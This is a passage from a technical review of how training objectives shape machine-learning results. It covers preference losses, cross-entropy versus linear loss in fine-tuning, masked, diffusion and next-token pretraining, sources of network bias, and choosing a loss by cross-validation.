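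The tuning was not equal either. Li fixed the settings in advance and gave SimPO β = 0.1 and a target margin γ = 0.5, a ratio γ/β of 5. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) uses β = 2 and γ = 1, and gives the recommended ratio as about 0.5. SimPO's poor result on the smaller model may therefore be due more to its settings than to the loss. Even with those settings, it was the best method on the largest model, at 85.8%.

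*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) comes closer to equal tuning, because it searches a grid of settings for each loss. At their best settings, DPO, SimPO and a version of DPO that corrects for the length of answers scored within 0.05 points of one another on average. Across all the settings in the grid, however, the two newer losses did better than DPO, so they still had an advantage for someone who can try only a few settings.

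Preference losses also tend to do worse in other people's papers than in the ones that introduced them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that its method beat all its rivals by about six percentage points with one model, while CPO and KTO, two earlier alternatives to DPO, did not beat DPO. The new method may well be better, but CPO and KTO also had reported gains when they were introduced, so a win in the paper that proposes a loss is weak evidence by itself.

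### How to read a reported gain

Unequal tuning can make one of two equally good losses look clearly better. Suppose the scores of both losses vary with their settings, following the same bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. If a researcher tries 20 settings for the new loss and one for the old, the new loss's best score will be about 3.7 points higher on average.

The choice of benchmarks can do the same. Suppose a new loss and an old one are equally good, and each has an even chance of winning on any benchmark. A researcher who tries ten benchmarks will find at least three wins for the new loss about 95% of the time, and could publish only those wins. The scoring method matters too. In Li's experiments with the largest model, SimPO beat ordinary training on correct answers by 9.4 points when answers had to follow a strict format, but by only about 0.6 points when the scoring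 accepted other formats.

A gain can also be real but limited to domains that suit the loss. If a researcher picks benchmarks from those domains, the results are correct, but it is a mistake to treat the benchmarks as typical. Schaffer suspected that this had happened with pruning.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to choose the domains before seeing any results. They would try the same number of settings for each loss in every domain, select among them on held-out data, and test the selected settings on fresh data with new random seeds. A lead that came from unequal tuning should disappear, and one that came from a lucky choice of benchmarks should not carry over to the new domains. If some gains remain, researchers would then change the property of the domain that is supposed to explain them, as Farebrother and colleagues did when they switched off sticky actions.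 A lead that depends on fit to the domain should shrink or reverse when that property changes, while a loss that is better regardless of domain should do at least as well as its rivals throughout.

The comparison also has to include several networks and training algorithms. A researcher who tested only VGG+BLSTM on Librispeech, or only ReBRAC on AntMaze, could conclude that the winning loss suited the data. The results for the other network and the other algorithm contradict that conclusion, and testing more domains with the same network or algorithm would not have shown this.

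## Can a change of domain reverse the ranking of language-model objectives?

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, it reads the start of a text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Developers first pretrain a model this way on a very large collection of text. They often add supervised fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on example questions with answers, and normally apply the same loss to the answer tokens.

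Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, fine-tuned the same models with different losses. They found that the best loss depended on how well the model could already predict the answers.

### From cross-entropy to a linear loss

They used a family of losses with one adjustable number, α:

f(p) = (1 − p^α)/α.

As α approaches 0, this becomes −log p, or cross-entropy. When α is 1, it is 1 − p, the linear loss. To see how the two train a model differently, consider the score that the model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. Raising the score of the training token increases p at the rate p(1 − p), and the slope of f is −p^(α−1). Multiplying the two shows that the loss pushes the score up with strength

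p^α (1 − p).

| Probability of the training token | Cross-entropy | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.035 |

Cross-entropy gives 9.9 times as much weight to a token with probability 0.01 as to one with probability 0.9, while the linear loss gives about nine times as much weight to the more probable token. Cross-entropy therefore concentrates on tokens to which the model assigned low probability, and the linear loss mostly strengthens predictions that already had substantial probability.

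The two losses also have different minima. For a yes-or-no question, the linear loss equals absolute error, which is not a proper loss. In the earlier example with 70% spam, its minimum is therefore at 100% instead of 70%. When α is between 0 and 1, the minimum lies between these two values, at about 84% for α = 0.5.

### Maths, medicine and text puzzles

Li and colleagues chose three kinds of task. They expected pretraining to have prepared models well for maths, which is common in pretraining data, partly for medical questions, and not at all for artificial puzzles that involve reading words drawn with keyboard characters. To check this, they measured the average probability that each model assigned to the training answers before fine-tuning. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five tests for maths and ten for medicine.

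| Task | Model | Average probability before fine-tuning | Cross-entropy | Linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | about 0.8 | 17.00 | **32.75** |
| Maths | LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.8 | 6.49 | **10.56** |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.56 | **35.13** | 35.02 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | **47.23** | 45.89 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | **35.20** | 0 |
| Puzzles | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.01 | **1.34** | 0 |

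With all four models tested, the linear loss did better than cross-entropy on maths and worse on the puzzles. On medical questions, their scores never differed by more than 1.7 points. When Li and colleagues varied α, accuracy on maths rose until α reached about 1 and then stayed level. On the puzzles, the best value was 0.1, the smallest they tried, and accuracy fell quickly as α approached 1.

The LLaMA-3.1-8B rows are the closest parallel to Schaffer's parity experiment, in which a new target reversed the ranking of two strategies. All three rows use the same starting model, but the better loss changes with the task.

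The evidence from the puzzles is weaker than the table suggests, because only Qwen2.5-7B learned to solve them. The other three models solved fewer than 2% with either loss. The difference between the losses is clearer on a second score, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely an answer resembles the right word. Cross-entropy led by at least 24 points with every model. But for the two smallest models, cross-entropy left this score close to where it had been before fine-tuning, so most of the gap comes from the linear loss lowering the score. LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both ended at exactly 10.15 under the linear loss. This could happen if both had learned to give the same answer to every puzzle, which is a natural failure for a loss that rewards putting all the probability on one option.

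Broader evidence for cross-entropy comes from fine-tuning in seven languages with little training data, including Yoruba and Nepali. Cross-entropy beat the linear loss in all seven with both models tested. Average accuracy was 16.1% against 11.5% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 16.2% against 13.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. These scores are also low, given that the test questions have up to ten options and guessing would get about 10%.

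Some of the linear loss's lead on maths may come from how the tests chose tokens rather than from better knowledge of maths. For the maths tests, the models drew each token at random according to its probability, while for the medical questions and puzzles they always chose the most probable one. Random drawing lowers the score of a model that spreads its probability widely, and the linear loss concentrates probability. If a solution has 200 tokens and the model gives bad tokens a total probability of 1% at each step, it avoids all of them only 13% of the time. Reducing that 1% to 0.1% raises the figure to 82%.

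Another experiment suggests that training on the surprising tokens did harm. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with cross-entropy only on tokens with a probability of at least 0.2 raised its maths score from 17.00 to 32.04, almost the same as with the linear loss. Li and colleagues conclude that improbable tokens in the worked solutions are mainly noise for a model already competent in the subject.

### What had to change for the ranking to reverse

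The maths and puzzle data differ in several ways, including the length of the answers and probably the number of mistakes in them. To isolate the effect of the model, Li and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 on the same 140,000 general instructions, once with each loss, and had an automatic judge compare the answers. After adjustment for answer length, the linear loss won 41.0% of comparisons at three billion weights, 49.6% at seven billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. In a similar test on maths, the linear loss did better at every size from three to 32 billion weights, and its lead grew with size.

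The domain was the same for all three sizes, so a change of domain cannot explain this reversal. The larger model had more knowledge from pretraining and therefore needed a different loss. Similarly, Tarasov and colleagues found that cross-entropy helped one algorithm and hurt another on the same maze data. Li and colleagues describe model size as the only change in the comparison of general instructions, but the learning rate also fell, from 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the smallest model to 10⁻⁶ for the largest. Size is therefore a likely cause of the reversal, but not the only possible one.

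They also ran an experiment that changed only the noise. They fine-tuned two models on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, first with the original answers and then with some wrong answers mixed in.

| Model | Training answers | Cross-entropy | Linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | original | **91.0%** | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | some wrong | 27.2% | **85.0%** |
| Qwen2.5-14B | original | **95.0%** | 93.4% |
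| Qwen2.5-14B | some wrong | 27.0% | **91.6%** |

Noise is part of a domain, so changing the domain reversed the ranking here even though the model stayed the same. The result also shows that prior knowledge is not enough to make the linear loss better. Both models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning, yet cross-entropy did better with the original answers. The drop to 27% is suspiciously large, though. Li and colleagues describe the noise as small, and if 10% of the answers were wrong at random, the probabilities that minimise cross-entropy would still favour the right option. Something about the training may have magnified the effect.

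### The theorem behind the reversal

Li and colleagues also prove a theorem about the first instant of training. It compares how fast two losses raise the probability that the model produces the right answer, and it covers two extreme cases:

- A weak model gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.
- For a strong model, the probabilities of the right answer and the training answer add up to at least 0.55 in at least 70% of cases. Enough of these sums must also lie between 0.55 and 0.95 to leave room for improvement.

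The proof assumes that each question has a single right answer and that weight changes can shift every token's score equally easily. Under these assumptions, the linear loss improves the strong model faster than cross-entropy does, but the weak model more slowly. The full version in the appendix adds an essential condition on wrong training answers.

The table applies the proof's formula to a case with only two possible answers and gives the rate at which the probability of the right answer changes.

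| Starting probability of the right answer | Training answer | Cross-entropy | Linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | +0.018 | +0.0162 |
| 0.9 | wrong | −0.162 | −0.0162 |
| 0.5 | right | +0.25 | +0.125 |
| 0.5 | wrong | −0.25 | −0.125 |

When the training answer is right, cross-entropy is faster even for the strong model. The linear loss has an advantage only because a wrong answer does a tenth as much damage under it. In this example, the linear loss does better once more than about 1.2% of the training answers are wrong. The theorem therefore agrees with the OpenBookQA results, where cross-entropy did better until wrong answers appeared. It supports the claim that a model which is usually right should give less weight to training data that contradict it, which is narrower than the claim that strong models need a linear loss.

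The result for weak models is less informative. If the two answers each start with a probability of 0.5, the linear loss makes the same changes as cross-entropy at half the speed, so doubling its learning rate would remove the difference. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the learning rate would have to be 50,000 times as high. Hui and Belkin had to remove the softmax for a similar reason.

But slow learning probably doesn't explain the puzzle results. The experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that largely compensates for the overall size of the gradient. Li and colleagues also tried several learning rates with one model in each setting and saw no notable change over a wide range. And fine-tuning with the linear loss made the puzzle answers much worse, so the models were changing.

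### Masked and next-token pretraining

The choice of objective also matters in pretraining, when the model has no earlier knowledge. Masked language modelling, an alternative to next-token prediction, hides some of the tokens in a text and trains the model to fill them in from the words on both sides. It was long the standard way to train encoders, models that represent text for tasks such as classification or search rather than generate it. Some recent encoders first trained with next-token prediction have outperformed those trained with masking, but they were also larger and were trained on more text.

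To separate these causes, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues trained 38 models with 210 million to one billion weights (*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, 2025). Models of the same size had the same architecture and, in the main comparison, were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. For each test, the researchers fine-tuned every model with six learning rates and five random seeds, so unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the results.

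Masked training did better than next-token training at classifying whole texts and finding answers in a passage. At labelling individual words, such as the names of people and places, next-token training did equally well at two of the three model sizes and clearly better at the third, 610 million weights. The ranking reversed between tasks even with the same model size and pretraining data, so this looks like a bias that fits one domain and not another. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that labelling a word depends less on the words that follow it. But the clear lead appeared at only one size, and they warn that results can vary from one pretraining run to the next.

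The ranking also changed during training. At 610 million weights, next-token training was ahead for about the first 10,000 of 42,000 steps on classification and question answering, and for about the first 20,000 on search. Masked training then caught up and usually overtook it. Using next-token prediction for the first quarter of the steps and masking for the rest did better than either objective alone, and reliably beat masking. Stopping the comparison early would have given a different winner, even with the same domain and model.

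### Diffusion models and repeated text

Masked training can also produce a model that generates text. Training a masked diffusion model means drawing a random number r between 0 and 1 for each text, hiding each token with probability r, and having the model predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. The loss is the total cross-entropy on the hidden tokens divided by r, so that texts with few hidden tokens still count. To generate text, the model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps.

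When training text isn't repeated, diffusion models need up to 16 times as much computation as next-token (autoregressive) models to reach the same loss. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this still holds when text is scarce and the model has to read it many times. They trained 100 models of each kind on 25, 50 or 100 million different tokens. Both kinds used the same basic network, data and training settings, but they differed in which tokens they predicted and whether they could see later tokens.

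With 100 million tokens of training text, and the model size and amount of training recommended for a single pass, the next-token model reached a loss of 7.07 and the diffusion model 10.65. Giving equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary would score 10.8, so the diffusion model had learned almost nothing. After many passes the order reversed, with the best diffusion model reaching 3.55 after 500 passes and the best next-token model 3.71 after 50. The diffusion model also did better on eight of nine language tests. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that the computation diffusion needs to catch up grows as the amount of text to the power 2.174, so doubling the text multiplies it by about 4.5.

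In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar crossover with larger models. They trained models with one billion weights on 96 billion tokens in total, but varied how many of those tokens were unique. Diffusion overtook next-token training with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion unique tokens. With more than that, it had not caught up by the end of training. The crossover came earlier for larger models and slightly later for higher-quality text.

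Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the advantage to diffusion models learning to predict a text's tokens in many different orders, whereas next-token models always predict them from left to right. When they trained next-token models on up to 16 orders of the same text, the loss fell towards that of diffusion models.

### Was the next-token baseline too weak?

Both studies used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step, much like a penalty on their squared size. This value is common for models trained on each text once, but *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the best value for a fixed, repeated data set is about 30 times the usual one. The next-token models may therefore have done worse because their weight decay was too weak.

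Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* by changing one part of the training at a time. They trained models with 0.6 billion weights for 120 passes over three billion tokens.

| Training method | Average accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|
| Next-token | 46.83% |
| Next-token, with randomly hidden input tokens | 47.98% |
| Diffusion | 48.08% |
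| Next-token, weight decay 0.5 | 49.95% |
| Next-token, dropout 0.1 | **51.30%** |

Hiding input tokens gave the next-token model almost all of diffusion's gain, so the diffusion loss added very little. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did even better. This contradicts Ni and colleagues, who found that adding noise to next-token training helped but did not close the gap. The effect probably depends on where the noise is applied and how much is used. Prabhudesai and colleagues saw no benefit from dropout in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, while Gao and colleagues got their best result from dropout in the other main layers and found that a rate of 0.5 was too high. Their table lists no diffusion model with the stronger penalties, so it doesn't show that diffusion is worse.

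In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) strengthened the penalty for both kinds of model. The table gives the loss on new text after training on 100 million different tokens.

| Model size | Diffusion, decay 0.1 | Next-token, decay 0.1 | Diffusion, strong decay | Next-token, strong decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | **3.65** | 3.95 | 3.58 | **3.47** |
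| 257 million | **3.60** | 3.88 | 3.48 | **3.42** |
| 664 million | **3.68** | 3.82 | 3.39 | **3.37** |

Diffusion does better at every model size when weight decay is weak, but next-token training is slightly ahead when it is strong. Xu and colleagues call the two comparable in the second case, because the figure for diffusion is only an upper limit on its true cross-entropy. The tuning also favoured next-token training this time, because they searched for its best learning rate, number of passes and weight decay, then reused only the weight decay for diffusion. The gap shrinks as the models grow, so it is unclear which objective would do better in larger models.

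Much of the original reversal therefore arose because a weight decay suited to abundant text was too weak for scarce text. Diffusion suffered less because its random masking already discourages memorisation. The Bayesian formula λ = σ²/(nτ²) implies that the penalty should shrink in inverse proportion to the amount of data, and the searches by Xu and colleagues roughly agree. For four of their five model sizes, the best weight decay with 400 million tokens was a quarter of the best value with 100 million.

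These experiments varied the amount of text but not its source, so the crossover is not evidence that diffusion suits one domain and next-token prediction another. It more closely resembles Schaffer's finding that the value of pruning depends on how much data there is relative to the complexity of the target. The crossover is still evidence against any claim that one objective is better in all circumstances.

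Xu and colleagues found one change that helped everywhere they tried it. They kept next-token prediction but added 0.4 times the same loss on a copy of the text with some tokens hidden. On web text, this lowered the loss at all five model sizes, by about 0.006 for the smallest model and 0.03 for the two largest. It also helped at all five sizes on computer code, with settings chosen only on web text, so the change of domain did not reverse the ranking. They estimate that the gain is equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much text. However, the method needs extra computation at each step, and two domains are too few to establish a general advantage.

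### Predicting more than the next token

Other objectives train a model to predict tokens beyond the next one. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million weights on many passes through 75 million tokens of web text. The model was trained to predict a token up to five places ahead, with a marker at the start of each text to indicate the distance. They always tested it on predicting the next token.

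Ordinary training reached a loss of 4.015 before it began to overfit. Choosing all five prediction distances equally often gave 4.016. Choosing the next token about 64% of the time and longer distances progressively less often gave 3.870, and choosing equally between one and two places ahead gave 3.890. Predicting further ahead therefore helped when at least half of the training still predicted the next token, as the test does, but not when only a fifth did. Adding random wrong tokens to the input and some right-to-left prediction lowered the loss further, to 3.805. But Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.033, while Xu and colleagues found that 0.8 was best for a model of similar size with slightly more text. Stronger weight decay might have achieved part of the same gain.

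Looking ahead might matter more for tasks that require planning. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces four small tasks to test this. In one, the model has to produce two children followed by their shared parent, using family links learned from training examples. The score is the share of its outputs that are valid, new and different from one another. Suppose 70 of 100 outputs are valid. If 30 of those copy training examples and the other 40 contain 25 different answers, the score is 25%.

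They fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model on each task, using either next-token prediction or a method that hides the whole answer and trains the model to predict it all at once. Models trained with the second method scored higher on all four tasks and copied fewer training examples. Diffusion models also did comparatively well.

The family task suggests why. If the parent came first, the model could pick any parent and then list two of its children, so each token would follow from the earlier ones by a simple rule. With the children first, the model has to choose a parent before writing anything. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore expect next-token prediction to do better when the parent comes first. The two orders contain the same information, so such a reversal would closely resemble Schaffer's change of attributes, which turned parity into a simple target.

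They also argue that no order would suit next-token prediction for some of their other tasks. But they built all four tasks to require planning, so the results do not show how often ordinary text has this structure.

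## How much of a network's bias comes from its cost function?

A cost function can give several networks the same cost, in which case other parts of the learner determine which one is chosen. In the toy-block problem from Gordon and Desjardins, suppose all the training examples are stable blue cubes and unstable red spheres. Let shape be 1 for a cube and −1 for a sphere, and let colour be 1 for blue and −1 for red. A linear model gives each block the score w_s × shape + w_c × colour and predicts "stable" if the score is positive.

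Shape and colour always agree in training, so the cost depends only on the sum w_s + w_c. Under squared error, with targets of 1 and −1, every pair of weights that sums to 1 has zero cost. These pairs give different outputs for a red cube. If gradient descent starts at the weights in the first column, it ends at those in the second.

| Starting weights (shape, colour) | Final weights | Score for a red cube |
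|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.1) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.4, stable |
| (−0.1, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | −0.4, unstable |
| (0, 0), with colour coded as 2 and −2 | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.6, unstable |

In the first two rows, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference, which is the score for a red cube, never changes. Switching to cross-entropy would not help, because it also depends only on the sum of the weights. A penalty on the colour weight alone would leave (1, 0) as the only minimum, but the designer would already have to know that only shape matters.

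Held-out blocks from the same source would also be blue cubes and red spheres, so testing on them could not reveal the difference. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Such models can behave very differently in use.

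The cost function only partly determines what a network learns. The rest depends on the architecture (how the network's units are arranged and connected), the training data, the starting weights and the optimiser (the procedure that searches for good weights). To separate these sources of bias, researchers vary one, hold the others as fixed as they can, and compare the resulting networks.

### Replacing gradient descent with guessing

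In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested how much gradient descent contributes by training networks without it. In one method, guess and check, they drew all the weights at random and kept only networks that classified every training example correctly. These networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent to a similar training loss, adjusted for the size of the weights. Chiang and colleagues concluded that generalisation comes mainly from the architecture. Guess and check works only for tiny training sets, because random guesses at 16 yes-or-no labels are all correct only once in 65,536 tries on average.

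*Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the result still holds after switching from cross-entropy to squared error, but not after switching to an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. This is good evidence that architecture matters, but weaker evidence that the loss doesn't, because guess and check uses the loss only to decide which networks to keep, while in gradient descent the loss determines every step.

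Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem with the original comparison. Chiang and colleagues had started gradient descent from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large produce large scores, so once every example is classified correctly, the loss is already tiny and training almost stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small networks to distinguish handwritten 0s from 7s using 16 examples, and compared them with 2,000 guessed networks. All of them fitted the training data perfectly.

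| Method | Accuracy on new digits |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent from standard starting weights | 96.3% |

The last two rows have the same cost function, architecture, data and optimiser, so the starting weights alone account for a difference of 12.7 percentage points. Peleg and Hein also found that making networks wider improved gradient descent but hardly affected guessing, so they credited this gain to the optimiser. Making networks deeper harmed both methods similarly, so they attributed this to the architecture.

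These effects do not hold for every kind of network. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in some simplified models, guessing gets worse as width increases, until it is worse than gradient descent, but gets better as depth increases.

Guessing can still work well when a small network could explain the data. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) builds on a counting argument by Buzaglo and colleagues. For example, a network with 10 layers of 1,000 units has about nine million weights, but a network only 10 units wide might be able to give all the right answers.

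1. The large network reproduces the small one if 10 units in each layer do the small network's work and ignore the other units. This fixes about 10 × 1,000 × 10 = 100,000 weights, and the rest can take any value.
2. If each weight has 16 possible values, a random draw contains the small network with a probability of at least 16^(−100,000).
3. A network with an error rate above ε fits n random examples with a probability of at most e^(−εn).
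4. Once εn is well above 100,000 × ln 16, or about 277,000, nearly all the random networks that fit the data have an error rate below ε.

For an error rate of 10%, this requires about 2.8 million examples, while counting all nine million weights would require about 250 million. Madhow and Wang extend the argument to continuous weights and to data with some wrong labels. In this argument, the cost function only requires a good fit. Simple functions have an advantage because more settings of the weights produce them, which is a property of the architecture. But most tasks have far fewer than 2.8 million examples, so the proof does not show that this advantage is enough in practice.

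### Comparing internal representations

Networks with similar accuracy may still process their inputs differently. Researchers can compare their representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each picture in one of its layers. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the representations from two networks, with one row per picture, after subtracting each column's average. Then

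CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and is high if pictures that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. Suppose one network represents a cat, a dog and a lorry as −1, −1 and 2, and another represents them as 2, 2 and −4. Both put the animals together, so their CKA is 1. A third network that groups by colour might give −1, 2 and −1, and its CKA with either of the others is 0.25.

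Ciernik and colleagues (2025) measured CKA between every pair of 64 vision networks on 23 sets of pictures in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. They correlated the CKA values from each two sets to test whether pairs of networks that were relatively similar on one set were also relatively similar on the other. The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

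The networks fell into three groups by training objective. Thirty learned to predict labels, 14 learned to match pictures with text, and 20 were self-supervised, meaning they learned from pictures without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts. The correlations were highest among self-supervised networks and lowest between networks trained on labels and those trained to match pictures with text. Architecture made little difference, and network size mattered less than the objective.

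However, the networks' training data varied along with their objectives. Only the picture-and-text networks had trained on the largest collections, and none of them had trained on ImageNet. As a partial check, Ciernik and colleagues chose six reference networks that combined the three objectives with two architectures, and compared each with the larger groups. The self-supervised group again gave the most consistent results, whichever architecture the reference network had. In another test, which kept the objective the same and varied the data, four architectures trained on photographs of scenes were more consistent with one another than the same four trained on ImageNet, so training data also affect consistency.

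CKA can also mislead. *Representation Biases* describes how networks represent some features more strongly than others, depending for instance on how complex or common the features are. Strong features dominate the distances between pictures, so two networks that share one strong feature can look alike even if they differ in many weaker ones.

Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, used a different measure and more controlled comparisons. They broke down each of 162 networks' representations into 50 dimensions. One dimension might have high values for animals, and another for a certain texture. They gave each dimension a universality score, which is near 0 if the dimension matches those in other networks no better than chance and near 1 if it reappears consistently. The effect size in the table, ω², estimates the share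 of the variation in these scores explained by the factor that was varied.

| What varied | Number of networks | Effect size | p-value, corrected for five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Type of visual task | 23 | 0.60 | below 0.001 |
| Learning from pictures alone, with text, or both | 9 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

The 23 networks in the second row had the same architecture and were trained on the same pictures. Those trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on simpler image-processing tasks, such as removing noise, had the fewest. Six networks trained on a smaller version of ImageNet showed almost no difference from six trained on a larger one.

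Mahner and colleagues concluded that no single factor accounts for universality, but the objective may matter more than this suggests. With only nine networks, the test in the third row could easily miss a real effect, and its estimate of 0.38 is far from zero. The 23 networks in the second row all scored low compared with the full set, so their tasks explain differences within an unusual group.

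In both studies, "objective" mainly means what the network has to predict. Switching from noise removal to object recognition changes the correct answers as well as the loss. The studies therefore do not show that replacing cross-entropy with squared error, while keeping the same correct answers, would have a similar effect. *Are All Losses Created Equal* found largely identical test performance when only the loss changed, though this was in large networks trained for a long time.

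### Comparisons with the human brain

Other studies measure how well a network's representations predict the brain activity of people looking at the same pictures. *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* (2021) compared 72 networks and found clear effects of the training task but very little effect of architecture. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) compared 224 networks and found little effect of either architecture or objective when other factors were held constant. For example, networks that learned from pictures alone and networks that learned from pictures with text predicted brain activity almost equally well. The choice of training pictures had the largest and most consistent effect.

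A near tie on this measure doesn't imply that the objective had little effect on the network. Conwell and colleagues found that many networks predicted the brain similarly well even though their representations clearly differed, and suggested that the standard methods may be too flexible. Chen and Bonner (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They reduced each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions with little effect on its similarity to the brain. If the brain comparison depends mostly on what all networks share, it will miss much of what a particular objective adds.

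In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) kept a single self-supervised objective and varied the network's size, training length and type of picture. All three affected similarity to the brain. The average correlation between predicted and measured brain activity rose from 0.096 with 21 million weights to 0.107 with 1.1 billion. Networks trained on ordinary photographs also matched the brain better than those trained on the same number of satellite or microscope images. The factors interacted, and large networks trained for a long time on ordinary photographs matched the brain best.

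### Why there is no single percentage

These experiments show that changing what a network has to predict can change its representations more than switching between common architectures does, but that large differences can remain when the cost function is fixed. They don't support a general figure for the cost function's share of a network's bias, because any such figure depends on what the researchers compared.

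The share of variation that a cost function explains depends most directly on the range of cost functions compared. Raugel and colleagues used one objective, so it explains none of the variation in their results. Among the 23 networks that Mahner and colleagues compared, the visual task explained about 60% of the variation, but the tasks ranged from removing noise to recognising objects. Two similar recognition tasks would probably have given a much lower figure. The share can also change with scale. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, report that architectures differ sharply in their similarity to the brain when data and computation are limited, but that these differences shrink with more training.

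How much an objective matters also depends on the outcome measured. Ciernik and colleagues found many pairs of networks that were highly accurate on ImageNet but had dissimilar representations, while accurate networks tended to have similar representations on the flower and pet photographs. An objective could therefore have a large effect on representations and a small one on accuracy, or the reverse, depending on the pictures.

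The effects of two factors may not be additive, even with a fixed set of alternatives and a single measure. The maze scores from Tarasov and colleagues illustrate this. They replaced squared error with cross-entropy in three algorithms, so any two of the algorithms give four average scores. A standard calculation divides the variation among those four scores into parts due to the algorithm, the loss, and the particular combination of the two.

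| Algorithms compared | Due to algorithm | Due to loss | Due to combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC and LB-SAC | 99% | 1% | less than 1% |
| ReBRAC and IQL | 65% | 8% | 27% |
| IQL and LB-SAC | 54% | 19% | 27% |

The loss's share ranges from 1% to 19%, even though the tasks and the two losses are the same in every row. The 27% in the second row can't be attributed to either factor alone, because cross-entropy helped ReBRAC but hurt IQL.

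## Can a suitable objective be chosen or learned from data?

The best loss can depend on the task, the network and the training algorithm, so designers rarely know in advance which loss to use. They usually try several and keep the one that does best on held-out data. Schaffer examined this practice in *Selecting a Classification Method by Cross-Validation*. His experiments showed that choosing a method by cross-validation can perform better on average than using any single method for every problem, and that it reduces the risk of a poor result. But he also concluded that cross-validation is as much a bias as simpler strategies are, and that using it appropriately likewise depends on prior knowledge.

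### Choosing with held-out data

Suppose cost function A gives 80% accuracy on some problems and 60% on the rest, while B gives 60% on the first group and 80% on the second. For each problem, a designer trains one model with each cost function, tests both on 20 held-out cases, and keeps the one that scores higher, flipping a coin if they tie. If the two models' mistakes are independent, the designer picks the better model about 92% of the time.

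| Share of problems that suit A | Always use A | Always use B | Choose by testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61.0% | **79.0%** | 78.4% |
| 50% | 70.0% | 70.0% | **78.4%** |
| 95% | **79.0%** | 61.0% | 78.4% |

Testing gives the same average accuracy whatever the mix of problems, so it is a safe choice for a designer who knows little about them. A designer who knows that more than about 92% of problems suit A should skip the test and use A. Schaffer therefore described cross-validation as a way to apply partial information about which methods are likely to work.

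Training accuracy cannot replace a test on held-out examples. A large network may fit every training example under either cost function, so both models may score 100%. Held-out examples can distinguish the models because neither was trained on their answers.

Schaffer's point about cross-validated pruning also applies to choosing a cost function. Testing on extra data from the same domain improves the choice in every domain. But cross-validation takes its test cases from the training set, which a designer who chose the cost function in advance would also have. Either way of choosing can therefore do better, depending on the domain.

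Held-out data also become less informative with repeated use. If someone tests 1,000 losses on the same 100 yes-or-no cases, and every resulting model is only guessing, the best will score about 66% on those cases but would score about 50% on new ones. *EvoRank* (2026), which uses a language model to search for better ranking programs, therefore advises judging results by a separate held-out audit instead of the scores from the search.

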